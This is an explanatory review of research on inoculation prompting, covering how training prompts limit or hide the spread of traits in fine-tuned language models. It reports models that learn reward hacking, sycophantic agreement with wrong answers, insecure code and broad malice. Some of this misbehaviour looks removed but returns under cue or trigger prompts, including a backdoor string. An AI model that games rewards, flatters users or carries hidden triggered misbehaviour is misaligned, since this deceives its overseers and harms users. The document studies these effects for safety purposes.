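Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to maths word problems so that each was correct, in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in reply to unrelated requests. Two other training runs used the same answers but began each example with a system prompt. When the prompt was "You always speak in Spanish," the trained model almost never replied in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

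The team repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed exactly one of the two habits, first with a plain helpful-assistant prompt and then with "Be concise" added.

| Prompt during training | English in capitals | Ordinary Spanish | English in capitals, concise | Ordinary Spanish, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Asks for Spanish | 35 | 4 | 75 | 0 |
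| Asks for capitals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |

The model in the first row learned both habits together, so its low figures don't mean that training failed. The other two rows show behaviour absent from the training data, since no training answer was in capitalised English or uncapitalised Spanish. But adding two words to the test prompt raised one of the rates from 35% to 75%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the test.

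The method also works when only some examples have the unwanted habit. After training on an even mix of Spanish and French answers, GPT-4.1 replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the team put the request for Spanish before only the Spanish answers, the model reliably replied in French.

Tan and colleagues then trained models with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment on all three. The models still wrote insecure code or expressed unpopular tastes without the prompt, so they had learned these behaviors, and the prompt had mainly limited how far the training's effects spread.

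### Four tests on small models

Wichers and colleagues studied whether a model could learn something useful from flawed answers. Each of their datasets demonstrates both a wanted skill and an unwanted habit.

| Model | Wanted skill | Unwanted habit | What the added instruction says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B base | Solving Python problems | Code that passes only the visible test | Make the code work only on that test |
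| Llama 3 8B | Scoring restaurant reviews | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | Such reviews have higher scores |
| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Behave as if the user's answer is correct |
| Qwen2-7B base | Persuasive replies on Reddit | Abusive replies | Write a mean and disrespectful reply |

With a well-chosen instruction, the unwanted habit became weaker in all four settings and the model kept most or all of the skill. In the coding setting, every training answer was a cheat, yet with two of the four instructions the trained model solved more problems properly than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think it learned to follow the format and write valid Python from these answers without learning to cheat.

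Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much less well. The instruction also had to name the right habit. In the greatest common divisor task, asking for praise made the trained model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes. Replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct" also made the method much less effective, though the two sentences probably don't imply very different things about the speaker.

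Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more likely to comply with requests to misbehave. In preliminary runs, longer training seemed to weaken inoculation's protection, perhaps because training gradually overrides how the model first interpreted the instruction.

### Three ways the prompt could work

One explanation, which the first section's table of speakers illustrated, is that the prompt changes what the answer implies about the speaker.

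The second explanation does not depend on the model inferring anything about a speaker. Suppose the training answer contains a word to which the model gives a probability of 1%. At the output, the error that drives the update is 1 minus that probability, or 0.99. If the request raises the probability to 90%, the error falls to 0.1, and the update shrinks to about a tenth of its size. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, saying that a prompt that makes the trait less surprising reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Wichers and colleagues likewise say that a model that already cheats when asked does not need to learn to cheat.

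On the third explanation, the model does learn the behaviour, but as a response to the prompt, so the behaviour disappears when the prompt is removed. Any constant feature of the training prompts could then act as the trigger, even one unrelated to the behaviour.

A formula from Wichers and colleagues helps to keep the last two apart. Let $T_0(s)$ be the strength of a trait in the original model under prompt $s$, and $T^*$ its strength in the training answers. Let $T_s(n)$ be its strength under a neutral prompt $n$ after training with $s$. If training succeeds fully under its own prompt, then

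$$T_s(n) - T_0(n) = k\,\big[T^* - T_0(s)\big]$$

The bracketed term is how far training has to move the trait under the training prompt, and $k$ is the share of that movement that carries over to the neutral prompt.

In an invented example, a trait is scored from 0 to 100. The original model scores 10 under a neutral prompt, the training answers score 80, and ordinary training under the neutral prompt raises the model to 80. If a relevant request already raises the original model to 70, training with that request adds only 10 points. When $k$ is 0.8, 8 of those points carry over to the neutral prompt, where the model ends at 18. An irrelevant prompt leaves the original model at 10, so training must add 70 points. With the same $k$, 56 carry over and the model ends at 66. But if the model ties the trait closely to the irrelevant prompt, so that $k$ is only 0.2, 14 carry over and it ends at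 24. Someone who saw only the final scores of 18 and 24 could easily think the two prompts had worked in the same way.

Wichers and colleagues estimated $k$ in a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini. They trained it on replies deliberately given two traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and measured eight traits for each combination of dataset and prompt, which gave 32 data points. The estimates of $k$ were consistently close to 1 and fell slightly for large changes, so almost all of the protection in this experiment came from the bracketed term.

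The same experiment shows that inoculation can also block a trait the dataset is meant to teach. When the prompt asked for brevity, the model did not learn brevity, and its learning of playfulness was almost unaffected. When the prompt asked for playfulness in a dataset meant to teach empathy, the model learned neither trait. Playful replies tend to be warm, so the request reduced the training signal for both.

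The three explanations predict different results in some further tests.

| Test | The prompt excuses the speaker | The prompt makes the answer likely | The model ties the answer to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed but irrelevant sentence | No protection | No protection | Protection |
| Use thousands of paraphrases of the request | Protection remains | Protection remains | Protection weakens |
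| Look at wanted traits in the same answers | Learned as usual | Learned as usual, unless the request also elicits them | Weaker without the prompt |
| Put the request back at test time | Little change from the original model | Little change from the original model | Behaviour returns in full |

### Sentences about honey and Venus

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports the first three of these tests. The post uses "conditionalisation" for the third explanation, in which a model learns to show a behaviour mainly when some pattern from training is present. It repeats seven setups from the two founding papers and adds training runs with fixed, irrelevant sentences, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" or a remark that honey never spoils. Other runs use thousands of paraphrases of the inoculation prompt. The post's own ratings of the evidence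 are as follows.

| Setup | Irrelevant sentences suppress some traits | A fixed inoculation prompt weakens wanted traits too | Paraphrasing brings traits back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
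| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Python problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Abusive Reddit replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In the first setup, a sentence unrelated to French or playfulness partly or fully prevented the model from showing what it had learned. A fixed request for playfulness suppressed both playfulness and French. Paraphrasing the request restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness, which is what a developer would want. In most of the other setups, however, paraphrasing also brought back much of the unwanted trait, and with insecure code it eliminated the reduction in broad misalignment.

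Even switching from one harmless prompt to another between training and testing can reduce misalignment. Models trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt were less misaligned when tested under "You are a helpful assistant" than models trained and tested under that second prompt. Neither prompt excuses insecure code or makes it likely. An experimenter who compared only the first group with an ordinary baseline might credit the training method for a drop in misalignment that came from the difference between the training and test prompts.

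In the Spanish and capitals setup, by contrast, irrelevant sentences strengthened both traits on general requests, although the third explanation predicts that they should weaken them. (On maths problems like those in training, the traits were already too close to their maximum for such an effect to show.) A fixed sentence therefore doesn't always become a cue, and it isn't clear what determines whether it will. The founding papers' unrelated instructions also gave little protection, which suggests that results with such prompts vary a lot between models and tasks.

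Another problem arises when a prompt asks for exactly what the dataset teaches, such as "give harmful medical advice" before harmful medical advice. If the model obeys, it makes few errors on the training answers and learns very little of anything. This is a trivial case of the second explanation. In the post's tests of two inoculation prompts on insecure code, the one that asked for insecure code worked, but the one that asked for general malice did not. Tan and colleagues had found that the general prompt worked well in GPT-4.1.

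The post's experiments used weaker models than GPT-4.1, and each data point comes from a single training run. Paraphrasing is also an imperfect test, because varied wording may slow genuine inoculation as well as remove a fixed cue. The post concludes that conditionalisation explains part of the published effects, and that how much it explains depends heavily on the setup. It doesn't claim that the original results have the wrong direction, and it says that when inoculation works well, it mostly acts on the unwanted trait.

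### When the content of the prompt matters

In some experiments, relevant prompts reduce broad misalignment clearly more than irrelevant ones. Tan and colleagues compared two prompts of similar length and form when training on insecure code. In one, they told the model that its code often has a subtle error but that it is honest about everything else. In the other, they told it only that users often ask it for code. Both prompts stayed the same throughout training, so either could have served as a cue, but only the first reduced emergent misalignment. A meaningless trigger string didn't reduce it either.

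They also tested a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a behaviour on. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 insecure answers whose prompts contained a special string and 6,000 secure answers whose prompts did not. The trained model was misaligned when the string was present. A system prompt prevented most of this by describing an assistant that turns evil only when the user's message contains an unusual token, without naming the string. A prompt that called the assistant evil but mentioned no trigger, and so did not match the pattern in the data, was much less effective.

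*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar comparison with placebo prompts in three models of 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had extra descriptions of well-behaved AI in their pre-training text. Strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the trait did better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which is where the behaviour should have been strongest if the model had simply tied it to that prompt. This is good evidence that conditionalisation doesn't fully explain the protection, but it doesn't separate the other two explanations.

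### Giving a new meaning to the same words

Tan and colleagues tested the role of meaning more neatly by keeping the words of the prompt fixed and changing what they mean to the model. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to reply in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under one of several prompts, and tested it as Bob. After training under a helpful-assistant prompt, Bob replied in German instead of Spanish. After training under "You are Alice", or under an explicit request for German, Bob still replied in Spanish. When the team skipped the first stage, the Alice prompt didn't prevent German from spreading to Bob.

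This fits the idea that a prompt limits spread by evoking something the model already expects. However, the first stage also taught the model to treat Alice and Bob differently, and it gave Bob his own language. Either could explain why German failed to spread, regardless of what the model had inferred from Alice's name. A related test with capitals and Spanish examined replies under a neutral prompt. The Bob prompt worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but the Alice prompt was weaker than an explicit request for capitals.

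In September 2026, O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried this on a much larger scale in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They took a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had only been through pre-training and added an invented token to its vocabulary. They then trained it on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, in a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning called midtraining. The documents described a special "quarantine" context, marked by the new token, in which AI systems misbehave for the sake of safety research but outside which they behave well. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice under a system prompt that placed it in quarantine, and tested it without the token.

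The midtrained model gave bad answers 21% of the time on advice questions and 17% of the time on broader tests of misalignment, compared with 49% and 41% for the model without midtraining. The same quarantine prompt before the advice gave no protection if the model had not read the documents, so a fixed cue was not enough here. Writing styles in the same training answers, such as German or Shakespearean English, still carried over to other settings. Documents about AI systems going rogue or helping malicious users also gave some protection against learning risky advice, although they weren't specifically about such advice.

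Besides defining the word, the documents show bad behaviour inside the context, which makes the later training answers more probable there, and describe good behaviour outside it, which may itself strengthen good behaviour. The tag was also a single new token for the midtrained model but several existing tokens for the comparison model. The results did not replicate reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 paraphrases of a plain request for harmful advice, reduced bad advice further and preserved the writing styles better. The invented word therefore takes more work and gives a weaker result, but it is evidence that training a model on documents about a prompt can give that prompt the power to inoculate.

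### Prompts for the clean examples

Standard inoculation puts the same request before every example, including any clean ones, which don't contain the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) suggest stratified inoculation, which keeps the request before the flawed answers but puts a variety of other prompts before the clean ones. Some of these prompts are neutral, some are irrelevant statements, and some are instructions not to show the trait. The training program also repeats the clean examples, so that a subset making up 5% of the data fills 25% of the training positions.

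They tested this on six combinations of models and traits, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one, the model was meant to learn French without capitals, and in another, technical financial vocabulary without harmful advice. In all six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less than with standard inoculation when prompts didn't ask for it. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average, and emergent misalignment was lower in the three setups with harmful advice.

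One comparison isolates the effect of the prompts unusually well. The team trained a model with standard inoculation on the same answers, repeated the same number of times, so that only the prompts before the clean answers differed. Repetition alone helped, but varying the prompts improved both measures further. Since the answers were identical, the prompts affected what the model learned from them.

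This is easiest to explain as learning from contrast, which may also be why persona-preserving regularisation works. Tests with missorted data support this explanation. The unwanted trait spread much more when the researchers put flawed answers among the supposedly clean ones, but its spread hardly changed when they put clean answers under the inoculation prompt.

The team also trained the model to show the unwanted trait when the inoculation prompt contained the right password and to behave well when the password was wrong or absent. In every setup, the right password brought out the trait much more strongly than any wrong or altered one. The password has no connection to anyone's character, so a model can tie a trait to an arbitrary string if it sees enough contrasting examples. Conditionalisation can be a nuisance for experimenters, but they can also put it to deliberate use.

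### When the model stops agreeing but doesn't correct

A model can show less of an unwanted behaviour without having learned the behaviour a developer wants. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* returned to the greatest common divisor task with a benchmark rebuilt to prevent shortcuts. It tested 16 inoculation prompts, each in two positions and with four training runs. When the prompt came after the user's message, the inoculated models agreed with users' false answers less often than models trained without inoculation, by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3 points for one prompt.

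But the models gave a genuine correction in fewer than 0.6% of replies in every condition. They refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree and then repeated the user's mistake. If inoculation had left the model with the idea of an honest assistant who was only following instructions, one might expect it to correct people. However, the training data may not have taught the model how to correct someone, since the user was always right in the original version of this task. Even so, measuring only agreement would have made these models look much better than they were.

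### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both founding papers used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, asking the model to cheat changes both which answers it produces and how it learns from them.

Suppose a cheat earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, and the model cheats with probability $p$. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average update towards more cheating is proportional to $p(1-p)$. If a request raises $p$ from 0.1% to 50%, this product grows from about 0.001 to 0.25. In supervised training the update is $1-p$, so the same request would roughly halve it. In reinforcement learning, asking for the cheat can therefore make a model learn it sooner if the model would otherwise hardly ever try it. If the model would have found the cheat anyway, a request that makes cheating common from the start leaves less for training to add.

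Using different prompts for generating answers and for updating the weights can avoid this problem. The model answers under an ordinary prompt, and the program then replaces that prompt with a request for the cheat before it updates the weights. According to Wichers and colleagues, Azarbal and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that it can reduce reward hacking.

How often a model cheats and how far the cheating spreads to other misbehaviour are separate questions. In the supervised experiments by Tan and colleagues, models inoculated during training on reward hacks kept cheating on small tasks like those in the data, but they cheated much less on realistic coding problems and were less misaligned in general. A developer who tested only the small tasks would conclude that inoculation had failed.

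The reinforcement-learning experiment by Zhao and colleagues measured only cheating, so it doesn't show whether the inoculated models that still cheated had become worse in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues report that inoculation midtraining can reduce misalignment from reinforcement learning without losing the instruction-following skills the training was meant to teach. They also found that, across their experiments, prompts similar to those in training could bring misalignment back.

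### Excusing the speaker or reducing the error

Most placebo prompts failed against broad misalignment, which leaves the first two explanations, and the second has more direct support. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and compared this with how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlations were 0.90 for restaurant reviews, 0.69 for abusive replies, and 0.57 for both sycophancy and reward hacking in Mixtral, another open model.

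How strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour before training does not always predict how well it inoculates. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen2 base model cheat on coding problems, yet they prevented it from learning to cheat. Three instructions brought out a lot of sycophancy but were poor inoculations. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment often fail to bring out the behaviour in the untrained model, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests. In the later sycophancy study, a prompt's strength before training also only weakly predicted its effect.

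Some of these exceptions may come from how researchers measure a prompt's effect. Suppose a prompt leaves a 99% chance that the model begins with a refusal, but makes harmful text likely once an answer has begun. Nearly all sampled answers would be refusals, so the prompt would seem ineffective. In supervised training, however, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, so the prompt would greatly reduce the error on every word after the first few. The probability of the training answers under each prompt would therefore be a better measure than the rate of bad behaviour in samples.

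Both explanations are compatible with the shared-parameter account. A prompt changes the activations during training, which changes the gradients. If a request for malice already activates the features that produce malicious text, training should strengthen them less. The account would have a problem only if it assumed that overlap is unrelated to meaning, which it doesn't have to do. Under that assumption, a placebo of similar form should work about as well as a relevant prompt.

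A prompt can separate the two explanations only if it changes the apparent speaker or the probability of the answer, but not both. An experiment by Tan and colleagues on subliminal learning comes close to this. GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training, and 25% of the time after training on numbers from an owl-loving copy of itself. The training prompt "You love owls" prevented the increase, and so did "You hate owls", but a prompt about loving birds did not. A person who hates owls is the wrong speaker for data from an owl-lover, so "You hate owls" can't have worked by explaining the data. Tan and colleagues suggest that training makes the word "owl" more prominent in general, and that any prompt containing the word already does so.

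The results for unpopular tastes suggest the opposite. Calling the assistant malicious and evil stopped misalignment from spreading, although there is no obvious reason an evil assistant would be fonder of out-of-tune recorders. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats such tastes as a sign of ill intent, which the prompt already accounts for. That would be a striking case of inference about a speaker. But they tested irrelevant prompts on insecure code, not on unpopular tastes, so the prompt here might have worked only as a cue.

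## Whether a behaviour stays in the context where it was trained

Inoculation prompting works only if what the model learns under the training prompt has little effect once the prompt is gone. Developers can't count on that, because in one well-documented case OpenAI rewarded a habit under a single personality setting and the habit appeared across ChatGPT.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into ChatGPT's verbal tics, which began after users complained that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

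The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found that the words were especially common in conversations with users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt describing a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI had trained this style with a separate reward. In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task.

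Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with the prompt as without it. But a third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI also found that as mentions rose during training with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

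The habit was concentrated in Nerdy answers but also spread to others, and these two findings are compatible. Suppose, with invented rates, that 0.78% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers mention goblins before the reward has any effect, because the Nerdy prompt asks for playful language. If training multiplies both rates by ten, they become 7.8% and 0.1%. The ratio is still 78, so in relative terms the habit has spread completely, having grown as much in other answers as in Nerdy ones. But the difference has grown from 0.77 to 7.7 percentage points, so by that measure the habit is ten times as concentrated in Nerdy answers as before. The concentration could come mostly from the prompt and the spread mostly from the reward.

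The case has a serious confound because OpenAI reused model outputs as training data. After the reward made creature words more common, some answers containing them became examples for supervised fine-tuning, so the next model could learn the words directly. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. These examples could explain the habit without either account of transfer.

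The parallel rise during training is better evidence of transfer, but OpenAI doesn't describe a matching run without the Nerdy reward, so something else in training could have raised both rates. The 120-model study by Zhao and colleagues avoids the feedback loop by training each model on a fixed dataset. In that study too, the spread of goblins varied greatly with the training prompt.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

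### The assistant's preferences in the user's turn

Traits can also spread from one speaker to another. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message saying that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks the assistant had to do. Heads meant a simple probability exercise, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

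The team repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides. The model consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome the assistant would prefer, while the pre-trained model it was built from usually stayed near 50%.

Marks and colleagues offer several interpretations of the result and don't think it favours any of them by much. The network itself may have acquired preferences that match the assistant's. It may instead have learned to write conversations in which events go the way the assistant would like, as an author might. Or the assistant's traits may have become more probable in everything the network writes, including other characters' words, an effect they call persona leakage.

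The effect also appears in models other than Claude. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, ran 400 versions of the test on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The score is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so an even split scores 0. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.08 and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.66, a split of 83% to 17%. The bias generally grew with size within each family, though one small Gemma model slightly favoured the harmful outcome. Models with only pre-training stayed near zero, with one mild exception.

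The bias also depends on the content of the later training. The developers of OLMo release copies of the model from each stage of training, so Nguyen could see when the bias appeared. In one version, the bias was still near its starting value after supervised fine-tuning and jumped when the developers trained on pairs of better and worse chat answers. It never appeared in another version whose pairs compared the quality of reasoning.

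Standard post-training adjusts the model's predictions only for the assistant's words, though it might still teach the model something about users. Nguyen points out that safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals. A model that learned about users from such data should expect more harmful requests, but the bias is toward expecting fewer.

Nguyen then tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give harmful advice in response to users' ordinary, harmless requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias became −0.14 after training on dangerous sports advice and −0.17 after risky financial advice, so the simulated user now tended to get the harmful outcome. The same kinds of training cut the bias from 0.62 to about 0.11 in Qwen2.5-14B and reduced it less in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

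A simple version of the inferred-context account doesn't easily explain these results. Evidence that the assistant is malicious shouldn't change how a coin lands for an innocent user, unless the model also infers something about the conversation as a whole. The shared-parameter account implies some leakage, because the same weights produce both sides of the dialogue, but that alone doesn't explain why the bias is so much larger in some models than in others.

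Nguyen leaves open whether the assistant's character affects how the model represents other speakers or whether training has changed the predictor itself. One could test this by training models to have other distinct characters and checking whether the coin's outcomes match each character's preferences.

### Where the assistant's traits stop

Other experiments suggest that the leakage has limits. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that features for the assistant's traits stay active when the model role-plays someone else but are absent when it writes characters in a story. Artificially changing some of these features affected the role-play personas but not the story characters. This may mean that the assistant is still present when the model plays a pirate on request, but that a pirate in a story is a separate character.

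*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives indirect evidence against the idea that a default assistant persona underlies and influences all the others. The study trained probes, simple formulas that estimate from the model's activations how much a persona would like a task. If the assistant were present underneath every persona, a probe trained on one persona and applied to another should make errors that lean towards the assistant's preferences. In 30 pairings of personas other than the assistant, the predictions were instead closer to the preferences of the persona used to train the probe than to the assistant's.

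The assistant can also pick up behaviour from story characters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on stories with two rival kinds of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones, who reacted differently to the same trigger. They then checked which reaction the assistant had picked up. Helpful, polite characters had the most influence, but when a system prompt made the assistant sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more strongly. Since both kinds of character shared a trigger, the difference came from how closely they resembled the persona the model was playing.

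### Misbehaviour that returns with the training context

A developer who finds misaligned examples in a dataset might dilute them with good ones, train on good behaviour afterwards, or add an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested all three. Each made models look much better aligned on ordinary questions, but the misalignment returned when the prompt resembled the training data.

One dilution experiment used a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mix with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. On three matched questions with a maritime theme, it gave misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time.

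The effect was much larger when the training data mixed insecure code with harmless chat. The models answered the eight standard questions with no system prompt, then with a prompt that asked for answers in a code-like format. The table also includes models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour.

| Model and training | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, code-like format |
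|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code then good chat | About 0% | 0.41% |

The dilution results are striking because even a dataset that was nine-tenths insecure code produced models that seemed fine on plain questions. The result for later training is much weaker, because 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from three training runs), and those ten were mostly to two questions.

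Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, but they cite some evidence of the same problem there. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a reward-hacking model safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

A linear example shows why dilution can hide a behaviour without removing it. Suppose the strength of misbehaviour is a weighted sum of the activations of two units. The common unit is 1 on every input. The cue unit is 1 when the training cue is present, 0.6 when a related cue is present and 0 on plain questions. Both weights start at zero.

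If training uses only bad examples with the cue and raises the output on them to 1, both weights end at 0.5. A plain question then gives 0.5 and a related cue gives 0.8. If training also includes good answers to plain questions, which hold the output on those questions at 0, the common weight ends at 0 and the cue weight at 1. Plain questions then give 0, but the related cue still gives 0.6. Someone who tested only plain questions would wrongly conclude that the good examples had removed the bad behaviour.

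The inferred-context account can describe the same result as two speakers, a decent one in chat and a malicious one in code. But the models had learned to be broadly malicious when the cue was present, giving harmful advice and endorsing extreme views on subjects unrelated to the training data. Evans's argument would lead one to expect a narrower malice after so many examples of good conduct.

### Inoculation prompts as triggers

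After inoculation, some misalignment also remained outside the training context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and tested it under other prompts. Some prompts that only described a truthful or direct assistant led to misaligned answers, but not in the original model or in models trained on secure code. Across the prompts they tried, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%.

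They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play, which worked in nine of ten training runs. With the special answer format but no system prompt, the models from those nine runs almost never gave their name as Hitler, compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. When the inoculation prompt was added again, they gave that name nearly 100% of the time, so inoculation had made the behaviour more reliable in one context while removing it from others.

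Prompts with the opposite meaning, such as an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought back the Hitler persona. This is hard to explain as inference about the speaker, because a sensible reader would take such an instruction as a reason not to expect Hitler. However, one loosely related prompt had no effect on some models and produced the persona 90% of the time in others. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought it back.

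An invented word doesn't fully confine a behaviour to its training context either. O'Brien and colleagues tested their quarantine model with system prompts that left out the special token but said the assistant was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode. The rate of bad answers to advice questions rose from 21% to 51%, 38% and 43% respectively. None of these prompts had produced bad advice on the same questions before the training on risky advice, so the model had learned the connection during fine-tuning.

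Misalignment spreads less when a model is trained on answers it already tends to give. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, under a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the lies, 21.6% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned under the training prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and two prompts with similar wording no longer triggered any misalignment. This may be because GPT-4.1's own lies were closer to what it already predicted, so it had less to learn and therefore less to associate with the prompt.

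Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning acts as a longer inoculation, because it states a harmless motive for the lie. That favours the inferred-context account, though reasoning also changes how probable the final answer is.

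### What brings the behaviour back

If a prompt with the opposite meaning can work as a trigger, a developer can't find the triggers just by looking for prompts with the same meaning. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a better predictor in the model's activations.

Researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of harmful advice under the same "malicious, evil" system prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. They then tried various other system prompts, recorded the activations at the last token before each answer, and compared them with the average for the inoculated training examples. For comparison, they had a separate language model score how similar the prompts' texts were. They did the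 same for a habit of writing in capital letters.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between each kind of similarity and how strongly a prompt brought the behaviour back.

| Model and behaviour | Similar activations | Similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, misalignment | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, capitals | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, capitals | 0.92 | −0.19 |

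The activations did better than text similarity in every case. For capitals, text similarity pointed slightly the wrong way, perhaps because a prompt that forbids capitals is worded much like one that asks for them.

The comparison somewhat favours the activations, because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation and had no similar choice for the text measure. A bigger problem is that they measured the similarity in the fine-tuned model just before the answer. By then, the activations may already reflect that a harmful answer is coming, and the training examples would share that feature. If so, the measure would detect misbehaviour that is about to happen without explaining what caused it. Kwon and colleagues say their finding is correlational. To test for a cause, they could change the activations directly and see whether the behaviour returns.

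*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a specially trained word as the inoculation prompt and compares six versions of training. The more a version shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with recklessness, the more the unwanted behaviour leaked when the word was absent. The Spearman correlation was positive in all six combinations of model and task, ranging from 0.49 to 0.94, though each was calculated from only six points, so the lowest could easily be due to chance.

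These findings suggest two things for a developer to measure. The first is whether training has changed the model's activations under ordinary prompts, which is associated with a behaviour that appears everywhere. The second is whether a prompt recreates the activations from training, which is associated with the return of a behaviour that had seemed to be gone.

### Good behaviour spreads too

Most experiments on transfer teach a model something harmful or silly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked whether good conduct also spreads. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations in fields such as health, law and education, and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about serious risks. A comparison model received the same amount of training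 on ordinary data only.

The model trained with the new data did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3, in the statistical sense.

A stricter test of transfer limited the 5% to conversations about health. The resulting model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly. On a test with impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 and the comparison model scored 0.136. A supporter of the inferred-context account could say that someone who is honest about a patient's prognosis is less likely to cheat on a programming test.

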